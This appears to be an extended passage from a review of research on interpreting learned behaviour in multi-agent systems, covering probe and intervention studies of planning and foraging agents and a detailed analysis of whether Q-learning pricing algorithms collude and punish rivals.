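In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether an agent planned. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Agents of this type do better when they get extra computing time before their first move. Planning would produce this improvement, but complicated rules of thumb might too.

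The network kept 32 values for each square of the grid, and the probes used these to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. They were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the values contained information about the future that a simple classifier could not extract from the puzzle itself. The predictions for all the squares often formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had more time to compute.

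Even if a probe is accurate, the network may not use the information the probe reads. For example, a prey's network might have two units that both encode the distance to the nearest predator, with only one connected to the part that controls turning. A probe could read the distance equally well from either unit, but changing the unconnected one would not affect what the prey does.

Bush and colleagues therefore changed the network's values. For each answer k, such as "left" or "never", a probe has a list of weights w, and its score for that answer depends on the weighted sum of the square's values g:

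score = w · g

Adding w to g always raises the probe's score for that answer, because the score goes up by w · w, which is positive. The higher score doesn't show that the agent will act differently. To test this, Bush and colleagues used puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the w for "never" along the short route and the w for the right direction at the start of the long one. In the network's last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

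The random changes are an important control because any large disturbance can send an agent off its usual route. The comparison with them, together with the routes that improved over time, is strong evidence that this agent planned. But that evidence comes from one agent in a puzzle where it could see everything and had no opponent. The same steps could settle whether a hider represents a seeker's future use of a ramp, and whether locking ramps depends on that representation.

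### Changing the hunger signal in a swarm

*Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2025) describes a similar intervention in agents that swarm. The researchers evolved 300 simulated foragers in a world with 400 patches of food. Each forager sensed its own store of food and what lay ahead along nine lines of sight. Selection favoured policies whose foragers ended with the most food, and nothing rewarded the foragers for staying close together.

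Ten evolved foragers still gathered when the researchers removed the food. The average distance to the nearest neighbour fell to about 17 units, compared with about 36 when they could not sense each other. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that another forager is a useful sign that food is near. The foragers gathered more closely when the researchers kept their food stores low.

Each forager's network had 40 internal units. In the network that Chaturvedi and colleagues examined, two of these units tracked the forager's store of food, which is unsurprising because the store was one of the network's inputs. To test whether the two units affected swarming, the researchers placed a motionless forager a distance of 50 units in front of one that was free to move. They then clamped the free forager's two units, holding them fixed at the value that normally goes with a nearly empty store. The network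 still received the true amount of stored food as an input.

| Forager's actual store | Steps to reach the other, units clamped to "hungry" | Steps to reach the other, units free |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86 | 1,411 |
| 25 | 507 | 3,192 |
| 30 | 627 | 8,476 |
| 35 | 709 | did not arrive within 10,000 |

This is much better evidence than a probe would have been, because changing the units changed the behaviour. Two further tests would strengthen it. Clamping two units that do not track food would show whether any disturbance speeds the forager up, and clamping the hunger units to "full" in a hungry forager should slow it down. The size of the effect varied between training runs, and the test involved a single moving forager approaching a motionless one, which is only the first step towards a swarm.

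### When no single network contains the behaviour

Two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than one, and three locked 36% more. Hiders also often divided the work of building, each bringing its own box. All the agents in the main experiments used copies of the same network, so the roles of "box carrier" and "ramp guard" cannot have been stored in different networks. The copies acted differently because they stood in different places and remembered different things. A researcher could learn how one copy responds to a partner by studying that copy alone, but the division of labour exists only when at least two copies interact.

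Intervening on one agent changes what its partners do, which in turn changes the situation the first agent faces. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, therefore reran the whole game after each intervention. They studied pairs of small language models in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. On average, the models switched between their two actions in 63.8% of rounds without communication and in 18.9% when each could send a short message before acting.

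In two of the models, Lorè and colleagues looked for a direction d in the network's activity that separates messages about mutual benefit from messages about self-interest. They then removed the part of the activity h that lies along d whenever the model chose an action:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The models then switched actions more often during the game. If the researchers had changed only one decision and kept the recorded history fixed, they would have measured the immediate effect but missed the partner's reaction and its consequences.

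Researchers can also treat the interacting agents as one system. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, looked for patterns of activity in one individual that rise and fall with patterns in another. They found such shared activity in pairs of interacting mice and in pairs of artificial agents, where it appeared as the agents began to interact socially. Disrupting the parts of the networks that contributed to it greatly reduced the agents' social actions.

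This shows that those parts mattered, but not that the sharing itself did. A unit that tracks the partner's position may well vary with the partner's own activity, and disrupting that unit would make an agent worse at responding to its partner whether or not the sharing mattered. To test the sharing itself, an experimenter could disturb only the timing that links the two agents' activity, leaving each agent's information about its partner intact.

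### Building the concepts in

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found little work on interpreting networks trained in groups. They recommend studying networks after training, with methods such as probes and interventions, but warn that the resulting explanations can be illusory. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes recording, for each collective behaviour, the components responsible, the causal evidence and the predictions that follow. Both papers mainly propose future research.

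In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead designed networks to be easier to interpret. Each agent has to pass its information through a small set of "concepts", between 8 and 24 in their tests, before it estimates the value of an action. Even with this restriction, the agents did at least as well as those trained by other methods in several cooperative tasks, including difficult battles in the video game StarCraft.

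It is less clear how much the concepts explain. The researchers assigned the concepts' meanings afterwards, by matching them to parts of the agents' observations. In one battle, a concept associated with a particular enemy became active just as the team began a counter-attack. Later, a measure of how much one agent relied on a teammate rose from an even split of about 0.50 to 0.54, which Sun and colleagues interpret as the agent supporting the teammate that was chasing the main target. Both observations are correlations from a single battle, and the second is small. One test would be to switch on the "enemy" concept by hand and see whether the team attacks.

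### Comparisons with animals

*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with animals. Pairs of mice received water only if both poked their noses into a port within a short time of each other, eventually 0.75 seconds, and 76% of pairs learned to do this more often than chance. They did worse with an opaque divider between them, so they were not simply keeping to the same rhythm. Artificial agents trained on a similar task also learned to wait when their partner was far away. Silencing a region at the front of the mice's brains reduced cooperation, and so did disrupting the units in the agents' networks that encoded "hold" and "proceed".

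Jiang and colleagues think this shows what any intelligent system needs in order to cooperate in real time. In UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, Weizhe Hong, a senior author of both mouse studies, makes a similar claim about how any such system processes social information. Mice and simulated agents are a small basis for a claim about all intelligent systems. The task itself also accounts for much of the resemblance. When only near-simultaneous actions earn a reward, a successful learner has to keep track of its partner and sometimes wait, and damaging the part of its brain or network that does this will make it less successful. Stronger evidence would come from finding a feature in the agents' networks that the task does not require, and then finding the same feature in mice.

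The comparisons for swarms are weaker. Mi and colleagues compared their prey with three older rule-based models of swarming, not with animals. Chaturvedi and colleagues relate their result to the asset-protection principle in biology, which holds that well-fed animals avoid risks while starving ones have to take them, but the foragers in their model cannot starve. Low stores may instead have been a sign that a forager was far from food, which would make following others worthwhile whatever the risk. Resetting the stores at random during evolution would break that connection. If hungry foragers then stopped gathering, the explanation would be that low stores had indicated distance from food, not that hunger had changed how foragers responded to risk.

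In a Donders Institute blog post, *Linking neuroscience to social-science using AI-agents*, Chaturvedi describes such models more modestly, as a cheap way to generate hypotheses without using animals. Biologists can test one hypothesis from the swarm by feeding the members of a group different amounts and measuring how far apart they stay. To distinguish the effect of risk from that of information, they would also have to vary whether a neighbour's presence is a reliable sign of food.

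## Pricing algorithms: do they punish rivals who undercut?

The pricing programs in this section store their policies in tables, so researchers can look up what a program would do in every possible situation. They still disagree about whether the programs punish rivals who cut their prices. The answer matters because many economists do not count high prices alone as collusion. They use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which firms collude when a scheme of rewards and punishments gives them a reason to keep prices above the competitive level.

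### Two firms and fifteen prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products. In each period both firms choose a price at the same moment, from a list of 15 that runs from 1.43 to 1.97. A unit costs 1 to make. Customers favour the cheaper product, but some prefer the other one anyway and some buy neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

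q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.473, and each firm earns 0.223. If one owner controlled both firms and maximised their joint profit, it would charge 1.925, and each would earn 0.338. Both firms prefer the higher price, but each would gain by undercutting the other, so this is a social dilemma.

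Each firm's program uses the Q-learning rule from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.95. It stores only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible states, and its policy sets one price for each. Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of programs, nearly all of them until neither policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

The collusion index measures how far prices have risen from the Nash price towards the monopoly price. For an average price of 1.775 it is

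(1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 / 0.452 ≈ 0.67

An index of 0 means competitive prices and 1 means monopoly prices. Calvano and colleagues calculate the index from profits instead of prices, which gives higher figures because profit changes little near its peak. Two firms that both charge 1.775, for example, earn about 0.322 each, roughly 87% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. The average profit gain in their main experiment was 85%.

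### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues ran an impulse-response test. They switched off learning, made one firm cut its price for a single period, and then let it return to its learned policy. They chose the cut that would earn the firm the most in that period. If both firms were charging 1.775, for example, the firm would cut its price to about 1.60, which would raise its profit for the period from 0.322 to 0.353.

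The rival then cut its own price. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. By then the firm that had cut first had a net loss of about 3 to 4% of its discounted profits, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation, and other results supported their reading. High prices largely disappeared when punishment could not have worked. Programs with no memory earned little more than competitive profits, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits (at a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%). Profits were also higher in the learning settings that produced harsher responses to a price cut. After a small cut, both firms went even lower before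 prices recovered, which Calvano and colleagues argued would not happen if prices were just drifting back to their resting point.

### What else sets off the response?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt the experiment in 2026. They trained 1,024 pairs for 2 million periods each and froze the policies. The average price was 1.775, the one used in the example above. The forced cut had the effect that Calvano and colleagues had reported, although what it means is disputed. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs prices returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%). On average it brought in 0.035 at first and cost 0.208 afterwards, in discounted terms.

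When a firm raises its price, its rival's profit increases. If two firms both charge 1.775 and one raises its price to 1.925, the other's profit for that period rises from 0.322 to about 0.396. Yet when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced such a rise, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after a cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024) had already found these price wars in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, along with evidence that programs can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and penalise departures from those too.

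These results rule out a strategy that responds only to harmful deviations, but not punishment altogether. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic collusion* that some punishment strategies respond to any departure from the agreed price, and that even grim trigger punishes price rises. They still find it puzzling that programs should learn to do this by trial and error.

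Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next paired the programs with scripted rivals. One played grim trigger, charging a cooperative price until it was undercut and the Nash price for ever after. Of the 2,048 trained programs, 1,577 undercut it within four periods and never cooperated again. Across nine scripted rivals the average collusion index was 0.155, and it reached only 0.22 against a rival that always charged the monopoly price. The programs evidently had no general ability to recognise and adjust to a rival that punishes. This is weaker evidence about whether they punish others, since here they were the ones being punished. They also could no longer learn, so they could not discover that the new rival differed from the old one.

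In another test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each program's reaction function with the responses that would earn the most in a single period. A reaction function lists the program's response to every price the rival might have charged, with the program's own last price held at its usual level. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84, so the programs had not learned the most profitable short-run responses. This does not rule out punishment, because a grim-trigger player, which responds to one rival price with a high price and to all others with the Nash price, would also score poorly.

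### Why prices come back

Once both policies are frozen, the last two prices determine the next two. Each of the 225 states therefore leads to exactly one state, possibly itself. The sequence must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats. The repeating state or cycle is called an attractor.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the steps from every state in every pair. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor, so prices in these pairs return to it after any disturbance. Their return after a price cut is therefore not evidence that the programs treated the cut as an offence and later forgave it.

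They also repeated the test on 1,024 pairs with randomly filled tables to see how often prices would return without any learning.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Forced cuts followed by a return to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

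Even the random tables brought prices back seven times out of ten. Training made the return faster and almost certain, and raised the level prices returned to.

Calvano and colleagues found much the same thing in 2020. In 92% of their sessions, prices reached their usual level from every possible state. They took this as a sign that the programs could restart cooperation after any disruption, including one caused by both firms at once.

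Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the count of attractors their pivotal test, but it cannot settle whether the programs deter undercutting. When two agents play Pavlov in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, all four possible states lead back to joint cooperation, so there is a single attractor and the return is just as automatic. Yet with that game's payoffs, no plan does better against Pavlov than steady cooperation, so an agent gains nothing overall by defecting. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), whose simulated market is simple enough for the strategies to be readable, reports that the most successful pricing programs had learned Pavlov.

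The random tables also don't explain why prices fell. If a program's prices in unfamiliar states were spread evenly over the list, they would average 1.70. The rivals in the 2020 experiment dropped to about 1.54, much closer to the Nash price. Trained programs therefore tend to charge a high price in the few states they know well and low prices in most others. This pattern is enough to make an ordinary price cut costly, whether or not one calls it a threat. It also weakens the argument from small cuts, because a table can lower prices further before they recover without any purposeful punishment.

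A table with one period of memory has enough room for a proper punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules by hand, both of which fitted into the same 225-state table. The first charged the Nash price whenever the rival's last price had been below a threshold. Against a rival that undercut for five periods, it punished for exactly five and then stopped. The second was a grim trigger that used its own last price to record that punishment was under way. Lack of room therefore does not explain why the trained tables contain no rule this orderly. The hand-written rules do not show that Q-learning could find one, however. Grim trigger never appeared in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, and they had a good explanation. The programs explore while they learn, so one of them would soon defect by accident and both would be stuck at low prices.

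### What happens with a new partner

Calvano and colleagues also re-matched their trained programs with new partners and let them continue learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered as the new partners adapted. The adaptation took less than a tenth of the original learning time.

That design mixes what the programs had learned beforehand with what they learned afterwards. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn separated the two in 2022 by switching learning off. In their version of the market with 20 prices, programs from different training runs reverted on average to Nash prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 new pairings of their frozen policies. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a price of about 1.53.

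The index still fell to 0.138 when both new partners had learned the same price, so different learned prices were not the only reason they failed. Two such programs would stay at their shared price if they started there, because each one's table tells it to keep charging that price. But the researchers started them from all 225 states, and most of the time they did not reach the shared price.

The high price is therefore a convention specific to the pair that trained together, and returning to it depends on both programs' learned responses. This rules out a single program having a strategy for colluding with any rival, but it does not rule out punishment within the original pair. Two grim-trigger players that cooperated only at one exact pair of prices would also end at the Nash price from nearly every starting point.

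### How a cut can lose money when a longer plan gains

A policy deters undercutting only if a rival cannot profit from any plan to undercut. To check this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one firm's policy fixed and calculated the other firm's most profitable plan. Each choice in each of the 225 states then has a known profit and next state, so the calculation can be exact.

The best plan earned 17.5% more than the learned policy on average. The median gain was 16.2% and the largest 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response to their partner. Both programs did so in only one pair, so the other 1,023 pairs were not in a Nash equilibrium.

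This is compatible with the finding that a price cut loses money in 92% of pairs, because the firm behaves differently after the cut in the two cases. In the impulse-response test, it returns to its learned policy, which leads both firms to charge low prices for several periods. A planner instead takes the rival's next move into account when choosing each later price. As an invented example, suppose each firm normally earns 10 per period.

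| Profit in period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| One cut, then the learned policy | 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 51 |
| One cut, then the best plan | 11 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 61 |

In the last row, the firm has found a price to which the rival, following its table, happens to respond with a very high price. The firm accepts a low profit in one period to trigger that response, undercuts the high price in the next, and repeats. Its profits continue to alternate between 13 and 8, so they average 10.5.

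The real gains must often also depend on exploiting odd entries in the rival's table. When both firms charge 1.775, a firm that undercut forever would earn only about 10% more, even if its rival never reacted. To gain 17.5%, it has to use those entries to get the rival to charge more than usual in some periods.

In 2020, by contrast, Calvano and colleagues calculated that both firms were playing a best response in about half of the sessions, and that a firm lost on average only 0.2% by not playing one. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit the programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this calculation looked for improvements from changing a single step and assumed that the firm would follow its learned policy afterwards. The 2020 paper fits this reading because it describes solving a system of linear equations, and the equations are linear only if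 the firm's later choices are fixed.

Checking single steps is enough to show that no plan is profitable, but only if the check covers every state. In the 2020 experiment, the average loss over all 225 states was 1.8%, nine times the loss on the usual path. Such small losses can add up, because with a discount factor of 0.95, a loss repeated in every period is worth 20 times as much as a single one.

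Which of the two deviations matters more depends on who is considering them. A manager who tries a brief price cut will see profits fall and may conclude that undercutting does not pay. To find the better plan, the firm would have to know its rival's table, or experiment for a long time while the rival's policy stayed the same. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the low prices after a cut may protect against such simple deviations, but call the deterrence incomplete. They conclude that high prices last because the programs never try the profitable deviations. The learned response makes an ordinary cut unprofitable, but it is too indiscriminate and too easy to get around to count as a full punishment scheme.

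### Does this count as collusion?

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues distinguish genuine collusion, in which firms keep prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation, from spurious collusion, in which firms could earn more by undercutting but fail to do so. To illustrate the difference, they simulated a market in which two firms sold identical products. Some pricing programs tried new prices at random, while others tried them because their starting values were very high, like the optimistic ones in the first section.

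The programs with high starting values reached high prices even when they had no memory or gave almost no weight to future profits, so retaliation could not have been the reason. Under those conditions, the programs that explored at random set prices close to cost. They earned more than 80% of monopoly profits only when they stored the last prices and gave future profits a lot of weight. Forced price cuts then led to punishment, but they did not when high starting values had produced the high prices.

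By this definition the audit's programs are a mixed case, because they avoid brief price cuts that would lose them money but also miss a chance to earn more. The best argument that the punishment is genuine is still that high prices depend on the programs' memory and patience. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used only one discount factor and one memory length, so they have not explained why prices should fall when programs have less memory or patience. The economist Xavier Lambin argues that the apparent punishment is spurious and that simultaneous learning causes the high prices.

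den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, had already objected to the use of the price pattern as proof. They studied a market with only two prices, which made it possible to examine every strategy, and showed that strategies which are not collusive can produce the same fall and recovery. They concluded that a proper test would have to check every deviation by a single firm. The best-response calculation in the audit does this for 15 prices. In the version published in 2026, they add that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. The two firms would also have to adopt the same program, with the same settings, at the same moment. That much coordination suggests to them that the firms would already need a cartel agreement.

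*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, by Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), takes the opposite starting point and treats the learned policies as an implicit "simple penal code", a concept from the economist Dilip Abreu. Such a code specifies a normal course of play and a punishment course for each player. If one player deviates, even from a punishment already under way, everyone switches to that player's punishment. The code is an equilibrium if no player can ever gain more by deviating than the punishment takes away.

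Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that this is a modelling assumption based on the 2020 experiment. It fits that experiment only loosely. A penal code requires policies that are optimal in every state, and the 2020 policies very rarely were. Under a penal code, play also continues unchanged if both players deviate at once, but one session that Calvano and colleagues examined closely suggested that the programs respond to joint deviations much as they do to single ones.

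Sivachandran and Paleja test for punishment by comparing how a program prices after its rival cooperates with how it prices after the rival defects. Their measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each price. It is 0 if the program prices the same way in both cases and 1 if its prices never overlap. They prove that a penal code with real punishments must produce a distance above a certain minimum. A distance above that minimum does not prove punishment, however, because a program using a randomly filled table would also respond differently to different prices.

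This measure might even miss some punishments. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) found that programs can learn schemes that ignore the rival's prices. High prices are stable under these schemes because a program that deviates then punishes itself. Something similar happened in the 2020 experiment, where a firm forced to cut its price slightly lowered it further as soon as it regained control.

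Sivachandran and Paleja then reduced each program's reward during training in proportion to the measured distance, and collusion fell substantially. This suggests that responses to defection had been holding prices up, but their method also pushes the programs' beliefs towards the competitive outcome, which could lower prices by itself. Results with the penalty alone would be more informative.

In all of these arguments, high prices count as collusive only if punishment sustains them. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, use a different definition, from Abada and colleagues. This defines algorithmic collusion as any lasting rise above competitive prices that learning programs produce without being designed to do so. The reasoning is that customers lose money when prices are high, whatever keeps prices there. By this definition,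 the programs in the audit collude, since their index was 0.67.

A regulator has to test the programs themselves if its definition requires proof of punishment, and a forced price cut will not be enough, but it can simply monitor prices if the definition depends only on harm. The audit also suggests a remedy that works under either definition, which is to break up the pairs, for example by making firms retrain their programs separately. But programs that are still learning can raise prices together again, as the 2020 re-matching experiment shows.

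### How far the audit reaches

Unlike Calvano and colleagues, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed number of periods and reset the prices every 10,000 periods. In case incomplete training had left more odd entries for a best response to exploit, they trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule and repeated the tests. A one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. The drop from 17.5% suggests that the shorter training accounted for some of the earlier gain, though five pairs are too few to say how much.

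The results also come from one demand formula, one discount factor and programs that store their policies in tables. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so it need not have the arbitrary entries that a table keeps for rarely visited states. It might learn to respond specifically to price cuts, or to keep prices high with an unfamiliar partner. The tests with forced price rises, scripted rivals and new pairings would also work on networks. Counting attractors in this way would not, because it requires few enough states to trace where each one leads.

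## Pricing algorithms: how training leads to high prices, and evidence from real markets

The pricing programs audited in the previous section kept prices high even though, in nearly every pair, at least one program could have earned more with a different plan. Researchers have proposed four causes: exploration that fades too early, the starting values in the table, errors that two learners make together, and learning only from the price actually charged.

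### Why a program stops trying other prices

Once exploration has ended, a Q-learner charges the price with the highest entry in its table. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) shows that such programs will stay at a shared price forever if that price has the highest entry when exploration ends and no other entry exceeds π/(1 − γ), the discounted value of earning the shared price's profit π in every future period. This holds even if undercutting would be profitable, because a program that no longer undercuts never corrects its entry for doing so.

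A rough calculation with figures from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment shows that the second condition is easier to meet at profitable prices. The long-run value of a price is 20 times its profit from one period, which comes to 4.46 for each firm if both charge the Nash price and 6.44 if both charge 1.775. Early in training, when the rival still chooses almost at random, the best price is about 1.58, which earns 0.315 per period on average and so is worth 6.3. An entry of 6.3 left over from that time would draw a program away from the Nash price but not away from 1.775. Later experience revises many of these entries, so this is only a partial explanation, but it suggests why the programs would settle on high prices rather than low ones.

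Starting values can have a similar effect. If every entry starts at zero and every price earns something, the prices tried first get positive entries and untried prices stay at zero. Chica and colleagues proved that programs starting this way have a positive probability of locking in a high price. Their proof counts only the runs in which every firm happens to charge that price throughout the exploration phase. For two firms with 15 prices, the probability it guarantees is at most 1 in 50,625. The same argument works for the competitive price, so the theorem shows that lock-in at high prices is possible but not that it is likely.

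A second result applies to tables filled at random, but only if the learning rates used during exploration add up to less than 1/4. The audited programs used a learning rate of 0.15, so two periods of exploration bring the sum to 0.30 and break this condition.

Longer exploration eventually brings prices down. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied programs without memory in markets where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. Without exploration, any shared price can last for ever. If the programs keep exploring at a low, constant rate, they end up at the Nash price almost all of the time, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises.

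The delay occurs because exploration also inflates the entries for bad prices. Every Q-learning estimate includes the discounted value of the best entry, so if that entry is 6 and the discount factor is 0.95, a price that earns nothing still gets an estimate of 5.7. A program that later undercuts because of an inflated entry earns less than the entry predicted and stops undercutting, and both programs jump back to higher prices. Each round corrects some entries, but random exploration then inflates them again. The outcome therefore depends on which prices the programs explore as well as how long they explore. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one of the two programs from exploring unprofitable prices, prices reached the Nash level in a manageable time.

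### Errors that two learners make together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that learners can cooperate without any memory of past moves. This happens through what they call spontaneous coupling, in which the two learners' estimates go wrong at the same time because each one's payoff depends on what both do.

We can follow it by hand in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, where each agent receives 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3.8 and the other receives 1.8. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the agents ignore the future and, after each round, move the entry they just used halfway towards the payoff they received. In round 1, agent A defects as an experiment. After that, both agents choose the action with the higher entry.

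| Round | A's entries (cooperate, defect) | B's entries (cooperate, defect) | A's move | B's move | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50, 3.40 | 3.50, 3.40 | defect | cooperate | 3.8, 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.50, 3.60 | 2.65, 3.40 | defect | defect | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 3.50, 2.80 | 2.65, 2.70 | cooperate | defect | 1.8, 3.8 |
| 4 | 2.65, 2.80 | 2.65, 3.25 | defect | defect | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 2.65, 2.40 | 2.65, 2.63 | cooperate | cooperate | 3.6, 3.6 |
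| 6 | 3.13, 2.40 | 3.13, 2.63 | cooperate | cooperate | 3.6, 3.6 |

Defecting always earns 0.2 more than cooperating against the same move by the partner, yet by round 5 both agents have a lower entry for defecting than for cooperating. Each agent defected three times, and its partner also defected in two of those rounds. The entry for defecting then doesn't change until the next experiment, while the entry for cooperating rises towards 3.6.

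In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, agents that made random moves 10% of the time went through irregular cycles like this one and spent much of their time cooperating. Their game gives each player two dollars to keep or to put into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally. They derived a critical exploration rate of

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Both agents end up defecting above the critical rate, but below it they may settle into a mixture that is at least half cooperation, depending on the starting values. The critical rate is 67% for g = 1.8, which corresponds to the payoffs in the table, and 18% for g = 1.2. The proof replaces the step-by-step learning with a smooth approximation and assumes that both agents start with identical entries.

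The result changes if the agents also update the entry for the move they did not make, using what it would have earned. In the example, the gap between the two entries then moves halfway towards 0.2 each round. It rises from −0.10 to +0.05 after round 1, so both agents defect from round 2 onwards.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found the same contrast in simulated pricing. As Chica and colleagues summarise their work, programs that learned only from the prices they charged could sustain near-monopoly prices, while programs that also estimated the profit from other prices behaved competitively. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, reports that collusion fell substantially even when the programs knew only that demand falls as the price rises. Xu and Zhao proved that, in the class of games they studied, high prices cannot last when programs update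 every entry, even if the programs never explore.

Learning only from the price charged is therefore the most basic of the four causes. The other three lead to high prices because the program corrects a wrong estimate of what a price earns only when it charges that price. Real firms cannot fully avoid this problem, since they never see what another price would have earned and have to estimate it from a model of demand.

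Spontaneous coupling is a less convincing explanation of the 2020 experiment. Coupling does not require memory, but programs without memory earned little more than competitive profits in that experiment, so the high prices depended on memory.

### What a finer price list shows

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied the number of available prices from 15 to 200 while keeping the price range the same, and trained 1,024 pairs of programs on each list of prices for 2 million periods. A longer list makes the table much larger, because a program needs an entry for each price it could choose under each combination of last period's prices.

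| Prices on the list | Entries in each table | Average updates per entry | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Prices were lowest on the longest list, where most entries were never updated, so a lack of experience with undercutting is not enough to keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had predicted this fall. In their account, a pair of programs needs a lot of shared experience to learn to return to a high price, and a finer list spreads the same experience over more situations. Exploration then fades before either program has found a profitable way to undercut. High prices therefore require enough learning for the pair to coordinate, but not so much that either program discovers how to profit from undercutting.

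An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the best price against a rival that chooses at random. On the two longest lists, the standard deviation of the index across pairs was below 0.003. This suggests that the programs using those lists had barely adapted to each other and were charging what their starting values or early exploration favoured. Finer lists also had less training per entry, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Giving the 200-price table as many updates per entry as the 15-price table would take about 4.7 billion periods.

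### Which equilibrium learning selects

The results so far explain how learners get stuck. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, ask which equilibrium learners will reach if they do not get stuck. Their learners hold beliefs about how the others play and choose a nearly optimal response. They keep to it for a while, then test their beliefs statistically against what they have observed. If a learner's belief fails the test, it draws a new one at random. It occasionally draws a new one even when the belief passes, but less often the better it is doing.

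Their first theorem is that as these random changes and the testing errors become very rare, the learners spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria. If they all follow the same exploration rule, these are the equilibria in which the worst-off player does best. The worst-off player is the most likely to try something new and disrupt the equilibrium, so equilibria where it does well last longest.

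The second theorem is that a longer memory never lowers the worst-off player's payoff, as that player estimates it. The third applies this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If firms are patient, remember enough periods and can observe each other accurately, the designer can choose the learning settings so that every firm earns more than the competitive profit in every long-run outcome. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount, which is often the monopoly level.

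Wang and Wu's theory agrees with the 2020 simulations, where high prices also depended on memory and patience. But it predicts approximate equilibria, and the audited programs were far from equilibrium. Its learners are also given the game's payoffs, follow a common timetable and can restart the game to collect more data. The theory shows that learning can favour collusion for a reason other than ignorance, but it does not describe what the Q-learners did.

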